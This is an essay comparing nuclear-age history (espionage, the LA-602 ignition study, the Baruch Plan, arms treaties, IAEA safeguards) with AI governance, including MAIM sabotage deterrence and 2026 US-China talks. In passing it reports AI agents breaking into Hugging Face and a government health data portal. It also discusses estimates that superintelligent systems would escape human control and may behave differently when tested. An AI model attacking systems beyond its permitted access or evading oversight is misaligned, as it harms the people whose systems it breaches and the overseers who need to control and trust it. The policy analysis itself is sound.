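- In October 1945 Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, gave them a very detailed account of the plutonium weapon.

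One Soviet estimate put the total at 10,000 typed pages, and historians often estimate that the spying saved the Soviet programme one to two years.

Attempts at secrecy also revealed information. In 1940 Soviet scientists guessed that America was working on a bomb because the names of well-known physicists had stopped appearing in journals. In 1945 the American government published an official account of the project, then removed a sentence about a fault that can shut down reactors. Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and found the missing sentence.

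Ord estimates that key ideas leaked between two months and two years after each breakthrough. He therefore advises AI developers not to leave safety research until the last moment. He raises the main objection himself, that only the Soviets spied so successfully, and they had unusual help from communist sympathisers in the West. He guesses that spying will still work well for whoever tries it.

Despite the leaks, the Soviet Union did not test its first bomb until 1949, four years after the United States, partly because it was short of uranium. Whether an AI company's lead would last as long depends on what leaks. Rivals who learn only an idea must still train their own system, but rivals who copy a trained system's files need only the chips to run it.

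### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, physicists led by Robert Oppenheimer and Edward Teller were studying how a fission bomb might set off a larger fusion explosion. Teller noticed that the heat might also start fusion in the surrounding air or water and spread around the world. Arthur Compton, Oppenheimer's superior, recalled thinking it would be better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Ord reports that further calculations quickly convinced Teller and the others that a runaway explosion was impossible.

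Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report known as LA-602, which Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates to 1946, the year after Trinity, the first nuclear test. The reaction can spread only if a heated patch of air gains more energy from fusion each second than it loses as radiation. The three physicists calculated the ratio of loss to gain, which they called the safety factor, and found that it stayed above 1 at every temperature they considered. Its lowest value was only about 1.6, but heating air to the temperature at which this occurred would have taken a far larger bomb than anyone was planning. Even then, they expected a further loss of energy to stop the reaction.

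Physicists could answer the question because both quantities follow from well-tested laws and the composition of air, which is the same over New Mexico as elsewhere. Air also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is studying it. When physicists lack a measurement, they can assume the most dangerous plausible value and check whether L still exceeds G.

The report gives no probability of catastrophe. Compton nevertheless told the writer Pearl Buck, in a published interview, that he would have stopped the test if the chance had been above three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. The physicist Adrian Kent, in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, finds the argument in LA-602 convincing but cannot see how any meaningful calculation could have produced Compton's number. The Ukrainian technology site dev.ua misstates the number as one in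 three million, about a ninth of what Compton reported.

Some of those present at the Trinity test joked about the bomb igniting the atmosphere. Fermi reportedly took bets on whether it would destroy only New Mexico or the whole world. But the chemist James Conant, quoted on Wellerstein's nuclear secrecy blog, Restricted Data, briefly thought the atmosphere had caught fire when the flash lasted longer than he expected.

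Ord is less sure than Kent that the scientists handled the risk well. Wartime secrecy ruled out outside review, and the people checking the calculation wanted the bomb to work. He also points to the Castle Bravo test of 1954, in which American scientists expected one form of lithium to contribute no energy. It contributed more than the form they were relying on, and the explosion was three times as powerful as predicted. Ord argues that the chance of a major error in the ignition calculation should have been below 1%, yet a similar group made a major error on a problem they had studied for longer.

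The Castle Bravo error is a good reason to distrust the scientists' confidence, though it doesn't show that LA-602 was weak. Castle Bravo's designers had to predict the size of an explosion, so an error in either direction would have made them wrong. LA-602 only had to show that losses exceeded gains, and its margin was larger than 1.6 at the temperatures a real bomb could reach. Still, an overlooked reaction was the kind of mistake that could have mattered most, and a separate team might have caught one.

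### Can AI companies do a similar calculation?

In May 2025, The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* reported a proposal by Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who campaigns on AI safety. Tegmark wants companies to calculate a "Compton constant" before they release a superintelligent system. In a paper with three students, he defined it as the probability that such a system would escape human control, and he estimated it at 90%. PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests* quotes him as telling reporters, "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'". He hopes that a figure agreed by several companies would create political pressure for safety measures.

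AI has no theory comparable to the physics behind LA-602. Tegmark and his students had weaker AI models supervise stronger ones in a few games, including a debate, and fitted curves to show how the supervisor's success fell as the gap in ability grew. These measurements are useful, but no known law guarantees that the curves continue to superintelligence, or that a game captures what supervision would involve in a real company. The system might also behave differently if it could tell it was being tested. A company that chose different games or curves could reach a much lower estimate of the risk, and nobody could show that it had made a mistake.

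The Guardian described the 90% as the chance of an existential threat, which is different from the chance of losing control. People might lose control of a system and then regain it, or the system might do only limited damage.

AI companies can adopt some practices from the 1940s even without a theory. Compton said he would have cancelled the test if the risk was above a limit he had in mind, and AI companies could publish their own limits and the assumptions behind their estimates. Ord suggests that the wartime scientists could also have asked one team to find the strongest arguments against going ahead, and another to study the problem independently and see whether it reached the same answer for the same reasons. Neither check would produce a reliable probability of an AI catastrophe, but both could expose a bad argument before a company relied on it.

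### Warnings that proved wrong or remain disputed

The famine forecast of the 1960s is a well-known false alarm. In *Famine 1975!* (1967), the agronomist William Paddock and the former diplomat Paul Paddock argued that America should stop sending food to countries it could not save. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s. All three had real evidence. The world's population was growing by about 2% a year, and India was relying on American grain after two failed monsoons.

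Famines in the 1970s killed people in Bangladesh, Ethiopia and elsewhere, but nowhere near hundreds of millions. New varieties of wheat and rice, with more fertiliser and irrigation, raised harvests faster than Ehrlich had thought possible. The wheat research behind those harvests had begun in Mexico in the 1940s, and Ehrlich had written that no crash programme could prevent the disaster, so it doesn't make sense to say, as his defenders sometimes do, that his warning prevented it. The alarm about overpopulation also did harm, because it helped to justify India's campaign of forced sterilisation in the mid-1970s.

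The warning about self-replicating nanotechnology has never been tested in a comparable way. In *Engines of Creation* (1986), the engineer Eric Drexler imagined a molecular machine that could build a copy of itself in 1,000 seconds. After ten hours and 36 doublings, there would be about 69 billion machines, and within two days they would outweigh the Earth if they did not run out of material. People called this scenario "grey goo". Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, wrote in 2000 that humanity should give up some lines of research to avoid such dangers.

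The arithmetic was correct, but it did not show whether anyone could build the machine. The chemist Richard Smalley argued that nobody could, because the machine's "fingers" would be too thick and too sticky to place individual atoms. Drexler disagreed, but in 2004 he and a colleague wrote that useful nanotechnology would not need free-living replicators. Bacteria show that microscopic things can copy themselves, so the general idea was not absurd, but nobody has tested either side's prediction. Nobody has built such a replicator so far. Nobody has built advanced AI as this debate defines it either, but thousands of people are working on it, and each year's systems do more of what the definition requires.

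The year 2000 computer fault was different because engineers could demonstrate it in advance. Many programs stored only the last two digits of the year and would read 2000 as 1900. Anyone could set a computer's clock forward and see what broke. Governments and companies are estimated to have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and little went wrong when the date came.

The Y2K repairs may have worked. Some systems that people had missed did fail, and a hospital laboratory in Sheffield gave more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of the risk of Down's syndrome. But it is also possible that most of the money was wasted. The economist John Quiggin has pointed out that countries and small businesses that did very little also had few problems. However, they often used software that suppliers had already repaired for everyone, and some of those countries relied less on computers.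 Settling the matter would have required leaving many important systems unrepaired and comparing them with repaired ones of the same kind. The fault was certainly real, but nobody can say with much confidence how bad the damage would have been without the repairs. A successful effort to slow down or control AI would leave the same doubt.

### The warnings of 2026

In July 2026, researchers from competing AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. On Democracy Now!, Tegmark described it as a request to "build some brakes" so that developers could slow down if needed. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related case in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating globally. According to the news agency ANI, Anthropic committed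 to the first step on its own, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it.

These writers had more evidence than Szilárd did in 1935. He was warning about a reaction that nobody had observed, while Amodei was writing after AI agents had broken into a real company. But in 1939 Szilárd could settle in an afternoon whether uranium fission released neutrons, and nobody has a comparable experiment for AI. Once he had counted the neutrons, Fermi could no longer call them a remote possibility. The 2026 break-in showed what AI agents can already do, but people can accept that evidence and still disagree about superintelligence.

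The proposals also differ in that Szilárd wanted scientists to hide results, whereas Amodei wants outsiders to see more of what companies do. Both face Joliot's problem, though, because a company that slows down alone may be overtaken by one that does not. Breit solved this for American physics in 1940 because nearly every important paper went through a few journal editors, and because France was falling to Germany and almost nobody still objected. AI companies can build and sell a system without publishing anything, so journal editors have no such control over them. The physicists were also cooperating against a common enemy, but a pact on the pace of AI would have to include the rivals that each side most fears.

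The most unusual feature of the 2026 warnings is that the people giving them also make and sell the product. Szilárd's British colleagues suspected him of seeking profit, but in 1939 he had no job and was working with borrowed money. Many consultants who warned about the year 2000 fault did profit, but they did so by selling the repair. Manufacturers more often deny that their products are dangerous. When Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators would destroy the ozone layer, the companies that made the chemicals disputed it for years.

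People draw opposite conclusions from this. Some find a warning more credible when it could hurt the speaker's own business. Others see it as advertising, since a product powerful enough to take over the world sounds valuable, or as an attempt to get rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow. It helps to ask what the person making a proposal would lose if nobody else joined in. A company that lets evaluators in takes some risk, because they may publish embarrassing findings. A company that calls for everyone to slow down together gives up almost nothing until the others agree. The researchers who signed the July letter risked annoying their employers, but many of them presumably own shares in the companies too. A speaker's motives affect only how far to trust their word, and outsiders can check some of the evidence themselves.

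### Why a list of warnings gives no success rate

We can't use the cases above to estimate how often experts who warn of unseen disasters are right, because they include only the warnings that people still talk about.

Suppose experts gave 1,000 such warnings in the last century and 20 came true. If people remember 15 of the 20, along with 15 of the most embarrassing failures, half of the warnings they remember will be correct, although the true rate was 2%. The bias can also make warnings look less accurate than they were, because a warning that people act on early may prevent the disaster and then be forgotten or remembered as a false alarm.

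Hindsight also affects how we judge individual cases. Wellerstein calls Szilárd "half-crank and half-visionary" and says his patent looks visionary only to someone who filters out its many mistakes. If uranium had released slightly fewer neutrons, few people would now know about the patent, but Szilárd would have been just as reasonable in 1934. Grace asked Wellerstein whether he knew of other people who had predicted a problem many years ahead and done something useful about it. He could think of predictions, such as nuclear-tipped rockets, but said people had done little about them beyond investing in the technology. Ord similarly cautions that his own list of individuals who shaped the bomb's history somewhat favours people who turned out to have large effects.

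To calculate a usable success rate for such warnings, someone would need to compile a list without looking at the outcomes, such as every warning of mass death published in one journal over twenty years. They would also have to decide beforehand how to score a case like Szilárd's. He was right that the bomb was possible, but the German bomb never came. He had also asked to withdraw his patent only weeks before he heard of the discovery that proved him right.

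## When did nuclear rivals accept limits?

Scientists warned American and British leaders about a nuclear arms race before the first bomb exploded in 1945, but the United States and the Soviet Union did not sign a treaty restricting their weapons programmes until 1963. By then they had roughly 30,000 warheads between them. People who hope for a treaty on advanced AI need to know what changed in those eighteen years and whether the same could happen with AI.

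### The Baruch Plan

In December 1945, Stalin agreed to a United Nations commission on the control of atomic energy, and the American State Department needed a plan to present to it. A committee under Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal asked a group of consultants led by Oppenheimer to write one. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes the resulting Acheson-Lilienthal Report of March 1946 as the most detailed proposal of its kind from the United States.

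The consultants thought inspections alone would not be enough. They proposed an international Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's uranium and do all the work that could lead to a bomb. Countries could still run power stations on fuel that the authority had treated to make it useless for weapons. The consultants wrongly believed such a treatment existed. The authority would spread its plants around the world, so that if the scheme collapsed and governments seized the plants on their own soil, none would start far ahead of the others. America would hand over its bombs at the end, and the consultants set no date for it to stop making them. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, enforcement would have relied more on openness and cooperation than on immediate punishment.

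President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan, and soon regretted it. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", a line that Williams (2005) quotes in a retrospective for the Carnegie Endowment. By then he had changed the plan in four ways:

- No country could use its Security Council veto on atomic matters.
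- Violators would face "immediate, swift, and sure punishment", possibly including atomic attack.
- The process would begin with a survey of Soviet resources, and America would reveal nothing comparable at that stage.
- Private companies would mine and refine uranium, instead of the authority.

Zaidi and Dafoe call the survey a hidden American veto because the United States could have learned what the Soviets had and then withdrawn, having given up very little. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, made the same complaint at the time. He said the Soviets held only two cards, America's ignorance of their research and of their uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to keep playing.

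The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, replied five days later with his own plan. Countries would destroy their atomic weapons within three months of a treaty taking effect, punish violators under their own laws, and keep the veto. Only America had atomic weapons to destroy, and historians think Moscow never expected it to agree. Baruch concentrated on the veto, but it probably mattered little. The only real sanction against a great power was war, and no country needed a UN vote to start one.

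By mid-1946 both sides were negotiating mainly for propaganda. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which the others understood as a veto. According to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, the negotiations lasted until the first Soviet bomb test in 1949, and the commission ended in 1952.

### Why the talks failed

Some researchers blame the Baruch Plan's failure on its unfairness, and others blame distrust. Zaidi and Dafoe think there were more than enough causes for it to fail. After Hiroshima, Stalin was set on having a bomb, did not seem to fear an arms race, and would not let foreign inspectors in. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up the bomb project.

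Support in Washington was also weak. America had sent most of its soldiers home and wanted atomic bombs to deter the much larger Soviet army. Many officials expected the American monopoly to last for years, because they thought the Soviet Union lacked both good uranium and the industry to use it.

Two other obstacles had little to do with anyone's attitude. First, countries could only give up their weapons and secrets in stages, and whoever gave up more in the early stages would be worse off if the scheme broke down. Second, inspections of Soviet territory thorough enough to reassure America would also have shown it where to bomb, at a time when American planners had great difficulty finding Soviet targets.

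Zaidi and Dafoe caution that this is a single case and that one large shock might have changed the outcome, so they advise people to learn more from how the decision-makers behaved than from the result. Their caution is a little hard to reconcile with their view that the failure was overdetermined, since most of the alternatives they describe would have required a very different world. One historian suggests, for example, that Stalin might have died in 1945 and left more accommodating successors. But their advice is good, and it makes the two obstacles more useful for thinking about AI than the vote in December 1946. A pause in AI development would preserve the leader's advantage, and a country that opened its data centres first would take the greater risk.

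### What the superpowers agreed later

| Agreement | What the superpowers gave up | What they kept |
|---|---|---|
| Partial Test Ban Treaty (1963) | Nuclear tests in the air, in space and under water | Underground tests |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty (1968) | Helping other countries get nuclear weapons | Their own arsenals |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty (1972) | Nationwide defences against missiles | Two defended sites each |
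| Interim Agreement on strategic arms (1972) | Building more launchers for long-range missiles, for five years | The right to put more warheads on each missile |

None of these agreements was nearly as ambitious as the plans of 1946. Earlier attempts at modest agreements had also failed. *Working with the Adversary* (2023), from the American defence research institute CNA, describes President Eisenhower's 1955 proposal that each side let the other fly over its territory to check that it was not preparing for war. The Soviets refused. The two countries stopped testing nuclear weapons in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed in 1961 and America soon followed.

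By then, leaders on both sides knew what the weapons could do. The hydrogen bombs of the 1950s were hundreds of times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, and fallout from the Castle Bravo test had poisoned the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. In 1954 the Soviet premier, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that another world war would destroy civilisation. His rivals made him take it back, but Nikita Khrushchev, who soon displaced him, later adopted much the same view.

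In October 1962 an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, and President Kennedy ordered a naval blockade. Khrushchev withdrew the missiles after Kennedy publicly promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to remove American missiles from Turkey. During the crisis, one of Khrushchev's letters took about twelve hours to reach Kennedy. The following June the two governments agreed to set up a direct teletype link, and in August they signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty.

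The Cuban Missile Crisis probably helped bring about the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty, but diplomats had been working on a test ban since 1958, and fallout had already turned many people against testing. The superpowers also gave up little by signing. They left out underground tests because they could not agree on inspections, and the United States carried out more tests after 1963 than before.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty mostly restricted countries other than the two superpowers. Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* recounts a forecast by Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, including Sweden, Japan and Germany. Only China and, by most accounts, Israel had acquired them by then. Neither superpower wanted nuclear weapons to spread, and they started serious negotiations in 1965.

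Moscow worried most about West Germany, because Washington was planning a NATO nuclear fleet with mixed crews. Washington dropped the plan, and Moscow tolerated the existing arrangement of American bombs in Europe under American control. Countries without nuclear weapons agreed not to acquire them. In return, they could get help with civilian nuclear energy, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate on disarmament. Many also had a nuclear-armed ally to protect them, so they gave up less by forgoing their own weapons.

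The two governments did not need to trust each other. The Quincy Institute notes that they reached many such agreements during periods of intense distrust and even active conflict. In May 1972, President Nixon signed the missile agreements in Moscow two weeks after ordering the mining of the harbours of North Vietnam, a Soviet ally.

### Did mutual vulnerability make agreement possible?

Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues argue the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers were vulnerable to each other and found that limiting the spread of nuclear weapons served them both. Boudreaux and colleagues expect no similar agreement on AI until the major powers share an understanding of what a stable balance would look like and how restraint would benefit them.

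The timing only loosely fits the claim that nuclear rivals accept limits once each is vulnerable to the other. Each superpower could do terrible damage to the other by the late 1950s, yet the testing moratorium collapsed and the Cuban crisis followed, so mutual vulnerability was not sufficient. It is also unclear whether the Non-Proliferation Treaty required mutual vulnerability, since a country that is safe from attack still has good reason to stop others from getting the bomb, as the United States had in 1946. The missile agreements of 1972 are stronger evidence for the claim.

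Those agreements depended on mutual assured destruction, in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack. If each country has 1,000 missiles and a surprise attack destroys 90% of them, the victim still has 100, enough to hit the attacker's hundred largest cities, so neither side can gain by attacking. Past a certain point, more missiles add little safety. Starting with 2,000 would leave the victim with 200, but 100 would already be enough to deter an attack.

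Missile defences upset this calculation. A defence that could stop 100 missiles would be useless against a full attack of 1,000, but it could protect a country that had struck first and faced only the enemy's surviving missiles. Each side would then have a reason to strike first, or to build more missiles in case the other did. McNamara made this case to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, in 1967, but Kosygin thought it absurd to object to a country defending its people. Soviet scientists had been hearing the same argument from American colleagues at the Pugwash conferences, a series of private meetings. By 1972 the Soviet government had accepted limits on missile defence.

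Vulnerability therefore mattered partly as an idea, which some people had to explain and others had to accept. FIIA's *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, a Finnish briefing paper, similarly calls expert communities vital for AI policy too.

The results in 1972 were still modest. Because the Interim Agreement did not limit warheads, both sides put several on each missile and their arsenals kept growing. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, acknowledges this but says the talks prepared the way for later treaties that made deeper cuts. Such agreements can also end. America left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and New START, the last treaty limiting the two countries' long-range weapons, expired in February 2026.

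### Do the same conditions hold for AI?

By 1963 the American and Soviet leaders both believed that a nuclear war would ruin their own country, whoever started it. Governments do not yet share a belief like this about AI. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) quotes participants who said that when American officials met a Chinese delegation in Switzerland in 2024, the Chinese dismissed worries about runaway AI as almost theoretical. By May 2026, Anthropic's Mythos model had alarmed officials in Washington and Beijing, mainly because of what it could do in cyberattacks.

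Further incidents might bring the two governments closer, but evidence of danger doesn't always lead to restraint. Stalin knew what had happened at Hiroshima, and it made him want a bomb more. A government that sees an AI system break into a foreign network may conclude that it needs better controls or a more powerful system of its own.

A more serious difference is that nobody knows whether AI has a point beyond which further progress stops being useful. Zaidi and Dafoe note that the strategic value of nuclear weapons levels off once a country can retaliate after any attack, and they see no obvious equivalent for AI. In 1972 each side could accept a freeze because the other's extra missiles would not have changed much. If a slightly better AI system leads quickly to a much better one, a country might not feel safe stopping at any level.

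Nuclear weapons may restrict what AI can do for a country. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment argues that nuclear deterrence restrains even states with far superior technology. As long as China can retaliate, a country with much better AI cannot dictate terms to it. But AI might help a country find submarines or intercept missiles. If China doubted that its weapons would survive an attack, it would have much more reason to fear falling behind in AI, and less reason to accept a limit while behind.

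The superpowers' shared interest in keeping nuclear weapons from everyone else has a clearer parallel in AI. Neither the United States nor China wants terrorists to have an AI system that can attack power grids, or AI agents running out of control in its own networks. But the non-proliferation bargain would be harder to repeat for AI. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* points out that people can copy trained models indefinitely, while bombs need scarce materials. Companies also have commercial reasons to make their models widely available.

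Rivals can also reach agreements on AI that require them to give up little. In Peru in November 2024, the American and Chinese leaders agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, called it "a breaking of the seal". Like the test ban, the agreement left each side free to do almost everything else it wanted.

### Could sabotage deter a bid for dominance?

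Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang (then head of the AI data company Scale AI) proposed mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in 2025. They argued that the AI powers are already vulnerable to each other. A country that built a superintelligent system alone might dominate its rivals if it kept control of the system, and everyone might suffer if it lost control. Its rivals can't accept either outcome, so their threat of sabotage should deter it from trying.

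The three authors describe how a rival might escalate its sabotage of a system, first by spying, then by secretly interfering with the system's training, then by openly launching cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies. They think missile strikes would be a late resort and probably unnecessary. They want governments to make these steps clear in advance, put data centres far from cities, and be more open about what happens inside them.

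The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, but a country practising it threatens to act before a rival finishes building an advanced AI system, rather than to retaliate after an attack. A closer precedent is the preventive attack on the Soviet bomb programme that some Americans wanted between 1945 and 1949. Zaidi and Dafoe list several generals among its supporters, and the philosopher Bertrand Russell called for America to threaten war. Truman never ordered an attack. The American public was tired of war, planners expected a strike to start a much larger war, and the United States had only 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947. It also knew little about Soviet progress. Many officials were so confident of America's lead that they opposed a programme to detect Soviet tests.

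MAIM would face the same intelligence problem. The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold objected in 2025 that a government could miss a rival's breakthrough, or wrongly believe one had happened and attack needlessly. Satellites can find a large data centre but can't show what its chips are computing. Hendrycks and his co-authors rely on espionage and greater openness to provide that information, and the Soviet success at Los Alamos is a reason to take espionage seriously. But OpenAI was slow to realise that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and foreign spies would have to recognise such an event sooner than OpenAI did. A government might also mistake such an accident for deliberate sabotage by a rival.

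Rivals also need to know what would provoke an attack. A nuclear test is a distinct event, but AI Frontiers argues that the strategic value of AI is continuous, so there is no single moment when a country acquires it. Hendrycks and his co-authors are most worried about AI systems that do AI research without human help and so improve very quickly. But companies are likely to automate research gradually, and a rival could always argue for waiting a little longer. Defenders of MAIM can answer that nuclear threats also worked without exact limits, since nobody knew exactly which move against West Berlin would have started a war. However, each side knew that tanks crossing a border were close to the limit, while a new way of training AI gives no such signal.

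It is doubtful that sabotage would work for long. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which favours deterrence over an open race, expects sabotage to slow AI development but not stop it permanently. Attacks on nuclear programmes support this. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded with a larger, secret programme. The Stuxnet computer worm wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009, and Iran soon replaced them. *Against racing to AGI* also warns that if countries protected their AI projects well against hacking and other sabotage, only missile strikes would remain as a threat, which would be dangerously unstable. Some countries are also more exposed than others. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion piece in favour of MAIM, calls America's dependence on Taiwanese chips a "glaring vulnerability".

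The hardest requirement is probably restraint after an attack. A country that has just crippled its rival's project has a clear path to finish its own. Unless the rival believes that the attacker will also hold back, the sabotage will look like an attempt to win the race. The rival may retaliate, and both countries have nuclear weapons. *Against racing to AGI* takes the risk of escalation seriously, but expects deterrence to slow both sides if it works. For that slowdown to last, each side would need to reassure the other. They would face the problems of 1946 again, including who opens up first and how much inspectors can see.

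Hendrycks and his colleague Adam Khoja later answered critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, which defends deterrence largely on the grounds that the alternatives are worse. This is a fair reply to someone who would prefer an open race, since sabotage is possible whether or not anyone approves of it. It is less convincing against people who want a negotiated agreement, because MAIM would need much of the same openness as an agreement to be stable.

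### Is AI development an arms race?

In the 1930s the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson described an arms race with a pair of equations. For one of the two countries, the equation is:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

Here x is the country's stock of arms and y is its rival's. The term ky measures how strongly the country reacts to its rival's arms, ax is the restraining effect of cost, and g covers every other reason the country has to arm. The rival has an equation of the same form. In a pure arms race, x grows mainly because of ky, so an agreement that reduces y also removes most of the reason to increase x.

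AI is valuable to develop even without a rival. If the Soviet Union had disappeared in 1950, America would have had little reason to build tens of thousands of warheads. If China gave up AI, American companies would still develop it because customers pay for it. An agreement between governments would therefore remove less of the pressure to build than an arms treaty did, and would have to overcome strong commercial motives.

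Hatz finds that researchers tend to reject "arms race" as a description of AI competition as a whole, because AI is a general-purpose technology, but accept that there could be one in military uses such as autonomous weapons. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, argues that artificial general intelligence would probably follow the path of other technologies that do not themselves use physical force, and suggests studying whether and how states controlled earlier information technologies.

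A competition can have some features of an arms race even when it isn't over weapons. In a 2022 model reviewed by Hatz, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe combine the fears of nuclear rivals with the rewards of being first to a patent. They find that safety research can sometimes increase the danger, because a competitor that thinks its system has become safer may release it sooner. The danger in their model is particularly high when competitors are closely matched, so helping the country in second place catch up could make an accident more likely, even though it might make a treaty seem fairer.

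The race metaphor can mislead people about what winning means. In 2023, Katja Grace compared AI development to a crowd on thin ice with riches on the far shore, where anyone who sprints may sink everybody. Reaching the most powerful systems first is no protection if the main danger is that nobody can control them, but it may help a great deal if the main danger is that a hostile country will control them. People often disagree about whether to race because they disagree about which danger is greater.

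Governments can also make the competition more like an arms race by treating it as one. The National Institute for Public Policy, an American security think tank, describes the United States as publicly committed to winning an economic and technological race. In 2025, the American government cancelled a rule on AI exports two days before it was due to take effect, saying it would have stifled innovation. That July, China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization.

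### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

After a summit in Washington in late September 2026, the United States and China announced regular talks on AI and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The White House called the talks a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, using President Trump's preferred name for AI, while China called them an AI dialogue. The statements are otherwise almost the same and describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits.

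The closest nuclear precedent for the US-China AI channel is the 1963 teletype link, which also set no limits on either side. The governments set up the link after a crisis in which slow messages had nearly been disastrous, and the AI channel followed a summer of incidents. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* mentions the attack on Hugging Face and an Australian report that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health data portal. But the 1963 link connected two leaders who controlled their own missiles, while the first people to know about an AI incident will usually work for a company.

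Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that the American and Chinese governments would therefore each need to make their major AI companies report serious incidents, and would have to agree on which incidents are serious enough to warn each other about. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thinks the results of the summit may be close to the most that the relationship allows. He said that America is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. These conditions are less favourable to limits than those of 1972, when neither superpower expected to gain much by pulling further ahead.

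The White House signed a separate accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI on 29 September. The Associated Press, in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026), reported that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Trump called it "morally binding", but according to NDTV Profit it is voluntary and legally unenforceable. It might make the companies more careful, but it can't provide the compulsory reporting Triolo describes, and it does not involve China.

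In November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue had begun, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). He expected the two countries to share good practice on testing advanced models before release and keeping human judgement in command. They were still setting up the warning channel. Sullivan had said in May that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". Neither government has announced a limit on the AI systems it may build.

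## Could nuclear inspection methods work for AI?

If the United States and China agreed to limit AI, each would want to check that the other was complying. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons has no inspectors, but most proposals for an AI treaty include them, usually modeled on those of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). IAEA inspectors have a good record at sites that governments declare but a poor record of finding hidden ones. AI inspectors would probably also struggle to find hidden sites.

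### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

A nuclear bomb needs either plutonium, which forms in reactors, or enriched uranium, in which a plant has raised the proportion of the isotope uranium-235. Making this material is the hardest part of building a bomb, so inspectors concentrate on the material and pay less attention to knowledge of bomb design. This is input control, which means limiting a technology by controlling a scarce thing needed to make it. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, describes the procedure in countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons:

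1. The government declares every site that holds nuclear material, apart from mines, mills and some waste sites, and gives the agency the design of each plant.
2. The operator of each site keeps accounts of what arrives, what leaves and what remains.
3. Inspectors visit and compare the accounts with the material. They count and weigh containers, measure radiation and send samples to a laboratory.
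4. Between visits, seals show whether anyone has opened a container, and cameras record who has been near it. If neither shows anything unusual, the last count still holds.
5. When the figures don't match, the agency asks for an explanation, measures again or requests wider access. It can report a government to the UN Security Council for failing to show that it is complying, without proving that it is building a bomb.

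The agency also has to decide how much missing material matters. Its threshold is the "significant quantity", the amount it estimates is needed for one weapon, which is 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Critics say a bomb could need as little as an eighth of this. Inspectors come every one, three or twelve months, depending on the material, so that they would notice a loss before anyone could turn the missing material into a weapon.

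Inspectors can't test every container thoroughly, so they test a random sample and quickly weigh the whole set. Suppose a plant has 100 containers and the operator has taken a little material from ten of them. An inspector who tests 20 has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten, which is roughly the standard the agency sets for its most sensitive material. If the operator had emptied a single container instead, the same sample would probably miss it, but weighing all 100 would find it.

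Declarations are useful even when they are false, because a government that has to lie in detail may contradict itself. Syria told the agency that it had bought large amounts of the mineral barite to shield hospital radiotherapy rooms, but the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The agency later concluded that a building Israel had bombed in Syria was very likely an undeclared reactor.

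In about 50 years of full safeguards agreements, no country is publicly known to have tried to divert a significant quantity of nuclear material from a declared site covered by one. The International Atomic Energy Agency's verification budget was only about $150 million in 2022. However, governments that wanted a bomb could instead build a site and not declare it.

### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

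In the 1980s Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in buildings next to those inspectors were visiting. The inspectors had authority to check declared material at declared sites, and they did so. Iraq came close to making a bomb, and other governments learned how close only after a US-led coalition defeated it in 1991. Libya, Syria and Iran also built secret facilities under the same type of agreement without the agency noticing.

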